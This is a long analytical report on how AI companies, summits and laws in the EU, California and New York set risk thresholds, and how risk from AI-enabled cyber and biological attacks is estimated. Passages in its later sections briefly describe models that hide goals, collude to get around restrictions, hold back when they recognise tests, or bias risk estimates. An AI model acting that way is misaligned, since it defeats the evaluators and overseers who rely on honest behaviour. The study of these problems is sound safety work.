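Crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to ambitious security research, detailed records of all critical AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and stronger internal attempts to defeat its own safeguards. The company must also publish its progress and have at least one outside expert review it, but it doesn't have to pause. Most of these measures were already among the goals it announced in February, so the decision largely confirmed existing plans. Anthropic also recommends much stricter measures for the industry, such as a strong argument that not even its own chief executive could misuse its models to cause a catastrophe, but these remain recommendations.

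The decision also leaves unclear whether Anthropic's conditional promises to delay are now in force. They apply once the company has, or is about to have, a model that crosses this threshold. Anthropic says its newest released model doesn't cross it, but its expected progress does.

### A delay that no threshold required

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic postponed the release of its next model by six weeks. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to develop stronger protections against unauthorised hacking, and that Amodei might extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the delay as a pause in the general release of new advanced models to let safety measures keep up with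 development.

Anthropic held back the model nine months after withdrawing its promise to pause, and version 3.4 of its policy, still in force in December, contains no threshold for cyberattacks. So a company can hold back a model without having promised to, as Anthropic had said it might. But the delay applies to release, not development, and Anthropic chose its length and will decide when it ends. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although he now wants the industry to slow down and has proposed laws that would limit its speed. A six-week wait costs a company far less than an open-ended halt, so it is only a weak test of the claim that no developer can afford to slow down alone.

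## Have governments set thresholds of their own?

Governments have set thresholds that determine which AI developers must follow certain rules, and two American states have defined how large a harm counts as a catastrophe. None of these rules sets an acceptable probability of such a harm, and governments never agreed on the common thresholds that ministers discussed in Seoul.

### From Seoul to Paris

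At the AI Seoul Summit, ministers from 27 nations and a representative of the EU issued the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) on 22 May, a day after the companies made their pledge. They planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without appropriate mitigations, and hoped to develop proposals before the Paris summit. The UK government described this as an agreement to develop "shared risk thresholds", but that phrase isn't in the statement, and the ministers didn't promise to adopt any threshold.

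Governments also meant a different kind of threshold than the companies did. Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, said companies would set the level of risk beyond which they wouldn't release a model, while countries would work out where risks become severe. Ministers could therefore agree on which capabilities pose a severe risk without deciding how much residual risk is acceptable.

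The ministers gave two examples of severe risks: models that help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and models that evade human oversight. They didn't mention cyberattacks, for which several companies have since set thresholds. China took part in the summit but didn't sign the statement, although the Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed the companies' pledge.

That summer, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, held a *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*. It asked for views on possible approaches, opportunities and limitations, and drew 45 participants. In a separate study, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), 166 experts rated statements about thresholds on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The table paraphrases some of the results.

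| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Thresholds should be enforceable | 1.46 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| There should be a single risk threshold for unacceptable risks | −0.67 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds for now, and governments eventually | −1.03 |
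| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts were much less sure whether thresholds should be numerical values or ranges. On that question, 32 per cent neither agreed nor disagreed, the largest neutral share for any statement. The experts also didn't agree on how to justify a particular threshold.

Experts from the private sector were also less supportive than the others of basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds, the method that Koessler and colleagues recommend. Their average rating was −0.08, compared with 0.70 for everyone else. They made up only about a fifth of the respondents who gave their sector, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Schuett and colleagues add that the survey had no question about whether thresholds were a good idea at all, so the results may overstate support for them.

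At the Paris summit in February 2025, the OECD and the UK AI Security Institute brought together AI developers and people from the nuclear and aviation industries. According to the organisers' blog post, participants raised the usual difficulties of setting aviation-style limits for AI, and some replied that nuclear power was also new when its thresholds were first discussed. The organisers listed open questions, including how to measure each type of threshold and what should happen when a model crosses one.

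Governments did not agree on a common threshold in Paris or at the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. In June 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) gathered experts from government, industry and elsewhere to lay the foundation for a common standard for risk tiers, the levels at which a developer must respond to a risk. The initiative concluded that a complete standard "will require further work".

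The difficulty of estimating probabilities doesn't fully explain this outcome, because the ministers had set out to identify severe risks and the capabilities that could create them, which they could have done in words. By the time of the Paris summit, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all published capability thresholds that governments could have used as a starting point.

### What the laws fix

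A law can define the size of harm that counts, require a company to have a threshold, or limit the probability of the harm. The EU, California and New York have each done some of this.

| | EU Code of Practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
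| Size of harm | No figure for deaths or damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident | Same as California |
| Duty to have a threshold | Measurable tiers based on capabilities, at least one of which the model hasn't reached | Publish and follow a framework that describes how the company defines and assesses thresholds | Same as California, but "in detail" |
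| Accepted probability | The company decides and must justify its criteria | The company decides | The company decides |

All three also use computing power to determine which models they cover. The EU presumes that a model poses large-scale risks if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. California and New York set the threshold ten times higher, at 10<sup>26</sup>, and apply their duties about thresholds only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These figures are easy to check, but they are used to select models for scrutiny, not to judge which are too dangerous. The experts in the OECD survey widely agreed that computing power alone shouldn't determine whether a risk is unacceptable.

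### Europe: measurable tiers

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to manage "systemic risks", its term for the large-scale dangers of such models. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to do so. Developers may also comply by other means, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), which gave 2 August 2026 as the start date for enforcement.

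Under Measure 4.1, a company that signs the Code must define risk tiers for each systemic risk. The tiers are essentially capability thresholds, though the company may also consider a model's tendencies or risk estimates. If tiers are unsuitable for a risk that the Code doesn't specifically list, the company may use other criteria.

A company that follows the Code has to define a tier that its model hasn't reached, so if a model reaches the top tier, as Astra did for cyberattacks in OpenAI's own framework, the company has to add a higher one. It also has to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached, and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework. Regulators could then see forecasts like those Anthropic relied on in November 2026 but didn't publish.

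The tiers must also be measurable, which is stricter than the Seoul promise that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. Read strictly, this would rule out phrases such as "meaningful uplift" unless the company also explained how to measure it. But Measure 4.1 doesn't specify who must be able to make the measurement or how precise it must be, so the effect of the requirement depends largely on how strictly the AI Office interprets "measurable".

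The company must then add a safety margin for uncertainty. Suppose (with invented figures) that a tier begins at a score of 50 per cent on a hacking test and a new model scores 45. If users typically raise the scores of the company's models by 10 points after release by finding better prompts, a sensible margin would already put the new model in that tier. Under Measure 4.2, the company may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable.

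The Code does require companies to estimate the probability and severity of each harm, but it allows them to use words rather than numbers. Its examples include a score of "moderate" and a combination of "unlikely" and "high" impact. It also includes a numerical example, but the percentages are left as "X-Y%", much like the blanks in xAI's first draft.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, but must do so in advance, so they can't adjust their tolerance to suit a particular release. They can still revise their frameworks if they record how and why. The AI Office's best chance to influence what counts as acceptable is the requirement that companies justify how their tiers ensure that risks are acceptable. If it rejected a weak justification, it would begin to set its own limit, though only case by case.

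### California: a figure for the harm

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to harm on the scale shown in the table. An earlier draft set the threshold at more than 100 victims, according to a California State Assembly analysis. By September 2025, it was at its present figure of 50, according to another Assembly analysis. Legislators could halve the number without estimating how likely such an incident was, because it only determines which harms count as catastrophic.

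Harm above the numerical thresholds meets the definition only if it comes from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. If a model independently carried out 1,000 unrelated cyberattacks that each cost $5 million, the total damage would be $5 billion, but no single incident would come close to $1 billion. An attack that cost $2 billion also appears to fall outside the definition if human hackers directed the model at each step.

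The definition is stricter than several companies' own thresholds in one respect. A developer may disregard information that people can already get in much the same form from "a source other than a foundation model", such as a textbook. Foundation models are large general-purpose AI models, so an answer from a rival's chatbot doesn't count. This partly blocks the rising baseline that Raman and colleagues warn about.

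Large developers must publish how they approach "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law doesn't expressly require them to publish the thresholds themselves, so a framework like xAI's from June 2026, which mentions risk tiers without stating them, may be enough. The law also doesn't prohibit releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk. One company could accept a 1 in 100 chance of a catastrophe each year and another a 1 in a million chance, and both could comply if they described their thresholds, followed their frameworks and didn't mislead the public.

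SB 53 turns two of the looser Seoul promises into legal duties. A large developer must comply with its own framework, and must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. When xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 in August 2025, after the model had failed xAI's honesty limit, the company faced criticism but no other consequence. The same decision in 2026 could have broken the law, if the model was large enough for the law to cover.

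This duty makes specific promises legally riskier than vague ones. A company that promises to keep dishonest answers below 50 per cent can break the law by missing the target, but it is very hard to prove that a company has broken a promise to keep risks "acceptable". xAI dropped its last numerical limits six months after SB 53 took effect. The timing doesn't show that the law was the reason, but the law gave xAI no incentive to keep the limits.

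### New York: similar rules and a stronger regulator

New York's governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version, close to California's law, on 27 March 2026. But DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that New York's Department of Financial Services, unlike the agency that oversees California's law, has broad power to make rules under the act.

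Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include a large developer's failure to follow its own framework. For the smallest company subject to that duty, $3 million is about 0.6 per cent of a year's revenue, which is little compared with what a delayed release might cost. On 17 November 2026, the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

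The regulator could use its powers to demand clearer descriptions of thresholds. It is less clear whether it could also set a maximum risk, since the act is mainly about disclosure. *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a bill that Senator Gounardes introduced in the New York State Senate on 15 May 2026, would go further. As introduced, it would require the regulator to set minimum standards for companies' frameworks by July 2028, in order to "prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". The bill doesn't specify a probability, so the regulator would have to decide what level is unreasonable, after consulting academics, civil society and developers.

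President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard", and DWT thinks the California and New York laws could be prime targets. If a challenge succeeded, developers could lose their legal duty to follow their own frameworks in those states.

### The accords of late 2026

On 29 September 2026, companies signed a set of voluntary commitments with President Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which may affect how companies apply their thresholds. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

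Internal controls are the procedures a company uses to make sure it follows its own rules. Good standards could require each company to name who decides whether a model has crossed a threshold and what happens next. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found this missing at xAI. However, these standards wouldn't make a lenient threshold stricter.

Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, but it sets no common limit on risk. The signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). France and Canada signed both the Paris Call and the earlier Seoul statement, which included a plan to identify thresholds. The United States, China, Google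 and Meta didn't sign the Paris Call.

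## Can the probability of an AI catastrophe be estimated well enough to set a limit?

A government could set a limit on AI risk without an estimate, for example by declaring that no AI model may add more than 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a deadly epidemic. But it would need an estimate to tell whether a particular model was over that limit. In 2025 and 2026, several groups of researchers tried to produce such estimates for cyberattacks and biological attacks. Some of their estimates are good enough to tell whether a model is over a limit when the estimate is far from that limit, but none is good enough to settle a close case.

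### How a risk model is built

SaferAI, the group that also scored the companies' frameworks, published a general method in December 2025. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide the work into six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack.
2. Split each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. Split the chance of success further into the stages that an attacker must complete.
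3. Estimate every factor for a world without AI, using crime statistics, past cases and expert review.
4. Find a measurement of AI models that bears on each factor, usually a benchmark score.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could reliably solve benchmark tasks up to a certain difficulty.
6. Combine the answers by simulation.

Suppose criminal gangs attack small businesses with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. All the figures in the table are invented.

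| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 50 | 60 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 40 | 50 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 20% | 30% |
| Chance of then installing the malware | 25% | 35% |
| Chance of then locking the files | 50% | 50% |
| Damage per successful attack | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Expected damage per year | $25 million | $79 million |

No factor rises by more than half, but the total more than triples because the increases multiply. A company that tested only how well its model writes malware would see the chance of success at that stage rise from 25 to 35 per cent and might consider the change modest.

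In practice, each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between them, rather than a single figure. A computer turns these answers into a probability distribution for each factor. It then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, repeatedly drawing a value from each distribution and multiplying the values together. This produces a range of results, which allows a statement such as "we are 90 per cent confident that the expected yearly damage exceeds $1 billion".

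That range shows how unsure the experts are about an average year, but not how much worse a bad year could be. Murray and colleagues say their method probably underestimates total harm when rare, enormous losses account for much of it, and they recommend modelling those losses separately. The Seoul pledge is mostly about such losses, so setting a limit on catastrophes depends on the part of the calculation that the method handles least well.

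### Cyberattacks: one pilot and nine scenarios

SaferAI first tried the approach in March 2025 on a single stage of an attack, in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked experts how likely a cybercrime group was to create and deploy malware once it had tricked its way into a large company, and told them to assume a 25 per cent chance without AI. They then described puzzles from Cybench, the hacking benchmark that xAI also used, and asked for each one what the chance would be if it were the hardest puzzle the group's AI model could solve.

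Twenty experts received invitations, eleven accepted and seven stayed to the end. The researchers excluded two people who had misunderstood the question. The rest worked in two separate groups, with 15 minutes for each puzzle. The table gives their final estimates for four of the five puzzles. (Fewer experts answered the later questions.)

| Time the fastest human team needed for the puzzle | Group A (%) | Group B (%) |
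|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28, 29, 28, 28 | 25.5, 30, 25.5 |
| 42 minutes | 45, 41, 35, 45 | 27, 28, 28 |
| 123 minutes | 40, 32, 45 | 30, 30 |
| 244 minutes | 60, 55, 60 | 33, 33 |

The groups had the same test results and nearly agreed about a weak model, but their estimates for a strong one differed by 25 percentage points on average. Group A reasoned that many gangs have little technical skill, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a great deal. Group B thought that real attacks are messier than puzzles and that few criminals know how to get the best out of a model. Taking all the experts together, the researchers put the chance at 30 to 35 per cent with the models of the time, and at 40 to 65 per cent with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles.

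Agreement within a group is weaker evidence than it looks, because its members heard each other's arguments before answering again. One expert in Group B lowered their estimate for the easiest puzzle from 75 per cent to 30 per cent after the discussion. The others may have cleared up a misunderstanding, or the expert may have given in to group pressure.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) extended the method to nine complete scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The researchers approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. Those nine covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, because even that one required 50 estimates from each person. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different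 security specialists, and a human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

The AI systems of October 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing. It fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated specialists predicted that AI tools would sometimes hinder skilled attackers. But part of the fall came from the method rather than from AI, because the specialists' ranges were narrower and more symmetrical than those in the baseline, which removed some of the extreme values that had pulled the baseline average up.

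The ransomware scenario allows a comparison between human experts and simulated ones. The two groups mostly agreed on probabilities, differing by 6 per cent on average. For quantities, such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts' figures were up to 70 per cent lower. These differences compounded when multiplied together, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in total damage was in places more than ten times higher. The results for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low.

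The human experts also differed in how well they judged their own uncertainty. An expert whose estimate is far from the others' should give a wide range. Murray and colleagues measured how closely each expert followed this pattern and found correlations from 0.08 (hardly at all) to 0.8 (closely), with an average of 0.38. One expert estimated a factor at a third of its value without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline.

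Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but they consider the results useful for comparisons, such as deciding which kinds of attack to defend against first. The study's estimates for 2025 are also dated. By December 2026, OpenAI's models could take over the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network without help, so the study's significantly higher estimates for a hypothetical model that solves every benchmark task are probably a better guide to the present.

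### Epidemics: from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent a year

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. In the resulting study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3 per cent, or about one such epidemic every 330 years. The estimate rose to 1.5 per cent, or about one every 67 years, if AI models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. That condition was plausible, since Grok 4 had already outscored expert virologists on a practical test in 2025.

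*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches a similar figure with a different method. Its model combines historical cases, expert opinion and the frequency of comparable events. It assumes that AI adds 10 percentage points to the share of science graduates who can make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. Under these assumptions, the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic rises from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent. The paper equates this with 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion.

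Dividing the 12,000 deaths by the added probability of 0.85 percentage points gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. A tenfold error in that average would change the total as much as a tenfold error in the chance of an attack.

The two results are fairly close, although the first covers any epidemic that people cause and the second covers only lone attackers. Their closeness is mildly reassuring, but both depend on expert opinion, and experts who have read the same literature can make the same mistake.

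### Which uncertainties could research reduce?

In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) used a workshop with 22 experts to list the remaining obstacles to reliable estimates. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues found no consensus in September 2026 on what that is. More data or better methods would reduce some of these problems, but probably not all of them.

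Cyberattacks are common, so researchers can start from real records. These are patchy because criminals don't publicise their failures and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations, but more data would help. Deliberate biological attacks are so rare, and so unlike one another, that *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* calls the difference from cyberattacks "one of kind, not degree". Researchers can't look up how often attackers succeed at preparing a pathogen for release, so they have to ask experts how a hypothetical attacker would do. Careful interviewing can sharpen the experts' answers, but there are too few real attacks to check them against.

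The probability of losing control of AI is even harder to estimate, because there is no baseline without AI to start from. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) describes tests of whether a risk score predicted which AI models would fail in contained scenarios, where they could undermine rival systems, hide a second goal or work together to get around restrictions. Better experiments of this kind can show that a score predicts failures in the laboratory, but people would still have to judge whether those failures predict a catastrophe outside it.

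A risk estimate can depend heavily on how many people would attempt an attack, and that number is unknown. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) scores the instructions that an AI model writes for building a biological weapon. It estimates the chance that each step works, multiplies the chances together, and weights the result by the casualties such a weapon might cause. For the number of attempts per year, it uses the number of mass murders in 2017, which was 30. If only one mass murderer in a hundred would choose a biological weapon, the yearly figure is a hundred times too high.

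Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. Lack of skill can't be all that prevents them, so a model that supplies skill may lead to fewer attacks than a simple calculation suggests. But it could also give skill to the few people who want to attack and currently can't.

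Intelligence agencies could narrow the range, and so could AI companies, which can see what users ask their models. But they would only learn who is trying to carry out an attack now. Nobody can count the people who would start trying if an attack became easier. Murray and colleagues expect more attackers as the chance of success rises, but they haven't yet built that link into SaferAI's models.

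**Tests may not predict real use.** The two groups in SaferAI's pilot disagreed about this, and the researchers concluded that creating more puzzles of the same kind wouldn't resolve it. The problem was starker in the later study, which found no suitable benchmark for social engineering (deceiving people into giving access). It therefore based its estimates on hacking tests even for phishing, where it found the largest effect.

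Better methods, especially uplift studies, would help a great deal in estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe. In 2025, the company Active Site ran an uplift study to measure how much AI models helped novices with molecular biology lab work. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasts of biological risk converged into a "notably narrower range" after forecasters saw the results. They also saw each other's forecasts, so it is unclear how much of the agreement came from the trial. Researchers also can't recruit a state's best hackers for a trial, and a trial only measures models that already exist.

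**Models that may recognise tests.** If a model holds back when it detects that it is being tested, its score will be too low, and so will every risk estimate based on that score. Repeating the test would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the bias. Tests that closely resemble ordinary work would help, as would comparing the results with the model's behaviour after release. Using AI models to simulate experts adds a second problem, because the models are then estimating the danger from systems like themselves. Jackson and colleagues warn that more capable models might give biased answers, perhaps deliberately. Human experts avoid this problem but are slower and more expensive.

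Murray and colleagues assumed in their cyber study that attackers could use all of a model's capabilities, because people could still get around the safeguards on even the leading models. Their results therefore estimate risk without safeguards, not residual risk. To estimate residual risk, a company would multiply the results by the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards. If that chance could be anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 2, the estimate would vary fiftyfold.

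More data on how well safeguards resist attack would help most, and companies can collect it by paying people to try to break them. They would also have to keep checking that the safeguards work, given the gap Anthropic overlooked in its classifiers. The study also left out improvements in defence, some of which will use AI, and including them would lower the estimates.

Risk estimates omit scenarios that nobody has modelled. SaferAI's lists of attackers, targets and methods could be combined in 560 ways, and the cyber study covered nine. The selection favoured attacks that have been common in the past, so it would miss something like an AI agent spreading a worm through self-driving cars. Participants in the workshop suspected that many current methods produce only a lower bound on the total risk. A company has to establish that a model is under the limit before releasing it, and a lower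 bound can only show that a model is over the limit.

A more systematic search would find some of the missing scenarios. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) starts from an AI system's capabilities, knowledge, tools and access, and from the parts of society it could affect, and traces how each could lead to harm. This is less likely to overlook an unfamiliar danger than starting from well-known attacks. No method can list dangers that nobody has thought of, so the paper also recommends leaving an ample margin for them.

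### Is a rough number better than none?

Supporters of quantification argue that a number makes an expert's reasoning easier to challenge. If two people say that a model would help attackers "significantly", they may not notice that one means 5 percentage points and the other 35. In the pilot, the numbers revealed the disagreement, and the experts' written reasons showed that it was about the value of the puzzles as evidence, so the researchers knew what to study next.

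Observed outcomes can also show that a numerical estimate is wrong. Murray and colleagues give the example of a risk model that predicts a tenfold increase in damage from cyberattacks. If recorded losses stay flat, its makers have to find out why. This argument is strong for cyberattacks but weak for epidemics, because a decade without an epidemic would do little to show which of two estimates was closer. Such a decade would be 97 per cent likely at a yearly risk of 0.3 per cent and 86 per cent likely at 1.5 per cent.

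People can check the assumptions behind an estimate even when they can't verify the result. Workshop participants wanted modellers to record the evidence behind every figure and revise the estimate when that evidence changes. For example, if an estimate assumed that no model could get through a well-defended network, a test in which one did would show which figure was out of date.

Critics reply that a number can look far more reliable than it is. Some of the workshop's participants doubted that detailed models were worth building with such poor data, because extra detail may give "a false sense of accuracy" while the result still depends on a few guesses. A company can also act sensibly without estimating a probability, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when they added safeguards as a precaution in 2025.

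Their more serious worry is that a company could adjust its inputs until it got the answer it wanted. In the ransomware example, expected damage with AI was $79 million a year. Lowering all six factors by 30 per cent reduces this to about $9 million, while raising them by 30 per cent increases it to about $380 million, 41 times as much. Neither set of changes would look outrageous, since real experts disagree by more than 30 per cent.

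In a small experiment, SaferAI altered three of the twelve probabilities in a risk model, along with the reasons given for them, and sent the model to a security expert for review. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the experiment had only one reviewer, who worked in a field with plenty of data. An expert on biological weapons would have much less data to check an altered figure against.

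Verbal descriptions of risk are at least as easy to manipulate as numbers, and a company that manipulates them leaves no altered figure for anyone to question later. Numbers are the better protection as long as outsiders can see the inputs. Companies may not always be able to disclose these, because a detailed account of the weakest points in a biological attack would help an attacker. The workshop's participants favoured publishing the general findings and giving the details only to trusted bodies. The public would then depend on those bodies to notice any tampering, so their independence from the company would matter a great deal.

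Researchers have two main ways to avoid claiming too much precision. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends giving every quantity as a range of plausible values with probabilities attached. This works only if experts choose sensible ranges, and SaferAI's study suggests that many don't. Wisakanto and colleagues instead use broad bands, each covering roughly a factor of ten. An assessor who puts a risk between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year can tell that it is under a limit of 1 in 100, but not whether it is under a limit of 1 in 5,000.

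Whether an estimate is good enough depends on how far it is from the limit. The median forecast for epidemics implies that advanced AI adds 1.2 percentage points to the yearly risk, and the lone-attacker model implies 0.85 points. If we assume for simplicity that both describe the same danger, they are 12 times and 8.5 times a limit of 1 in 1,000. Even if each were eight times too high, the risk would still exceed that limit. With a limit of 1 in 100, the epidemic forecast is above the limit and the lone-attacker estimate is below it, and no research now under way seems likely to settle which is right.

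In such cases, Jackson and colleagues suggest using cautious assumptions and the upper end of the range when comparing a risk with a threshold. They would accept rougher estimates for less demanding purposes, such as choosing between safeguards, where two risk models can give different estimates of the total damage but the same answer about which safeguard would prevent the most. With ranges as wide as today's, the cautious rule would hold back some AI models that are safe enough.

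## Does the spread of answers reflect immature science or company choice?

Companies answered the Seoul pledge with vague descriptions, test scores and a few figures, and nobody can convert one company's answer into another's. One explanation is that the science of AI risk is too immature to support better answers. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* gives this explanation: "Frameworks vary, reflecting the early stage of the field." Three months later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also pointed to differences in companies' practices and in the risks they prioritize, which more research would do little to change.

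Written out in steps, the argument from the spread of answers to the state of the science is:

1. Companies with the same task gave incompatible answers.
2. A mature science of AI risk would have narrowed those answers.
3. The science of AI risk is therefore immature.

The science is immature, since the best estimates of cyber and biological risk are still too uncertain to settle close cases. But that doesn't mean companies couldn't have done much better.

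A lack of methods is only one of four possible explanations for the spread. Companies may also have had commercial and legal reasons to stay vague. The pledge was loose enough to allow almost any kind of threshold. And companies may have written their frameworks to guide their own staff, with little thought for outsiders who might check them. All four could be true at once, so the most useful evidence fits some of these explanations but not others.

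### Did the companies have the same task?

In Seoul, the signatories let each company choose its own kind of threshold, so their answers could be incompatible even if the science of measuring risk were mature. Guests asked how warm a room is would also give incompatible answers if one replied in degrees, another called it "stuffy" and a third said whether they would take off a jumper, even though thermometers work well.

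The companies used less of that freedom than they could have. Nine of the twelve frameworks have capability thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by the industry body, found that every member's framework covered at least two of the same three dangers: weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and autonomous AI behaviour. Companies therefore largely agree on which dangers to worry about and what kind of threshold to use, but they disagree about the baseline, how much help from a model is too much, and how large a harm must be to count.

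The disagreement about the size of the harm has little to do with immature science. xAI's 2025 figure was 100 deaths, while OpenAI's is thousands of people dead or gravely injured. Companies can decide how many deaths make an attack a catastrophe without knowing how likely the attack is. The British government's National Risk Register, for example, sets the threshold at more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage. AI companies could quickly have adopted that definition or any other, but the Frontier Model Forum found that they had no standard one.

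### What does a mature science narrow?

Mature industries disagree on how much risk is acceptable. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, their limits differ by a factor of up to 100,000. If that much disagreement is compatible with good science, disagreement among AI companies doesn't by itself show that their science is bad.

But those industries do state their limits in the same form, as a yearly probability of a stated number of deaths, so anyone can see which is stricter. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators very rarely state a risk threshold in words. A better second premise would therefore be that everyone in a mature science uses a common unit. AI companies clearly lack one, since nobody can convert "meaningful uplift" into a number of deaths per year.

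However, the older industries didn't get their common units from science alone. American nuclear regulators had a usable method for eleven years before they adopted numerical goals. AI companies have neither a reliable method nor a regulator that insists on a number, and either lack could explain why they have no common unit.

In February 2025, three days before the Paris deadline, the Frontier Model Forum argued that adequate methods for setting risk thresholds were not yet available. Its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) accepts that risk thresholds have the most direct link to harm but calls them "currently challenging to implement", mainly because historical data is lacking and failures could be unprecedented. The Forum therefore considers capability thresholds an "effective compromise". In its June survey, it added that AI frameworks deal largely with deliberate misuse,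 whereas aviation safety rules mostly deal with unintentional failures.

This conclusion suits the Forum's members, which at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. But it isn't only self-serving, because Koessler and colleagues, who favour risk thresholds, describe the same difficulties. The Forum sees a more direct role for risk thresholds "if and when" robust methods exist, while Koessler and colleagues want companies to start experimenting with thresholds now, partly because society will need a long time to agree on a limit. Both accept that current estimates are unreliable, so unreliability alone doesn't settle whether a company should wait.

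Researchers with no AI model to sell, including Raman and colleagues and Koessler and colleagues, have also avoided naming an acceptable probability. This is good evidence against a purely commercial explanation. It is weaker evidence that the necessary methods are missing, because both groups think companies and researchers should not choose the number.

### Adoption problems and innovation problems

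SaferAI's scores can be used to separate what companies can't do from what they haven't done. Stelling and colleagues calculated a *peer ceiling*, the score a company would get if it copied the best practice among the twelve companies on every criterion. Suppose three companies are scored on two equally weighted criteria. One scores 75 and 0 per cent, another 0 and 50, and the third 20 and 20. Their averages are 37.5, 25 and 20 per cent, so the median is 25. The peer ceiling is the average of 75 and 50, or 62.5 per cent, which is higher than any of the three companies' averages.

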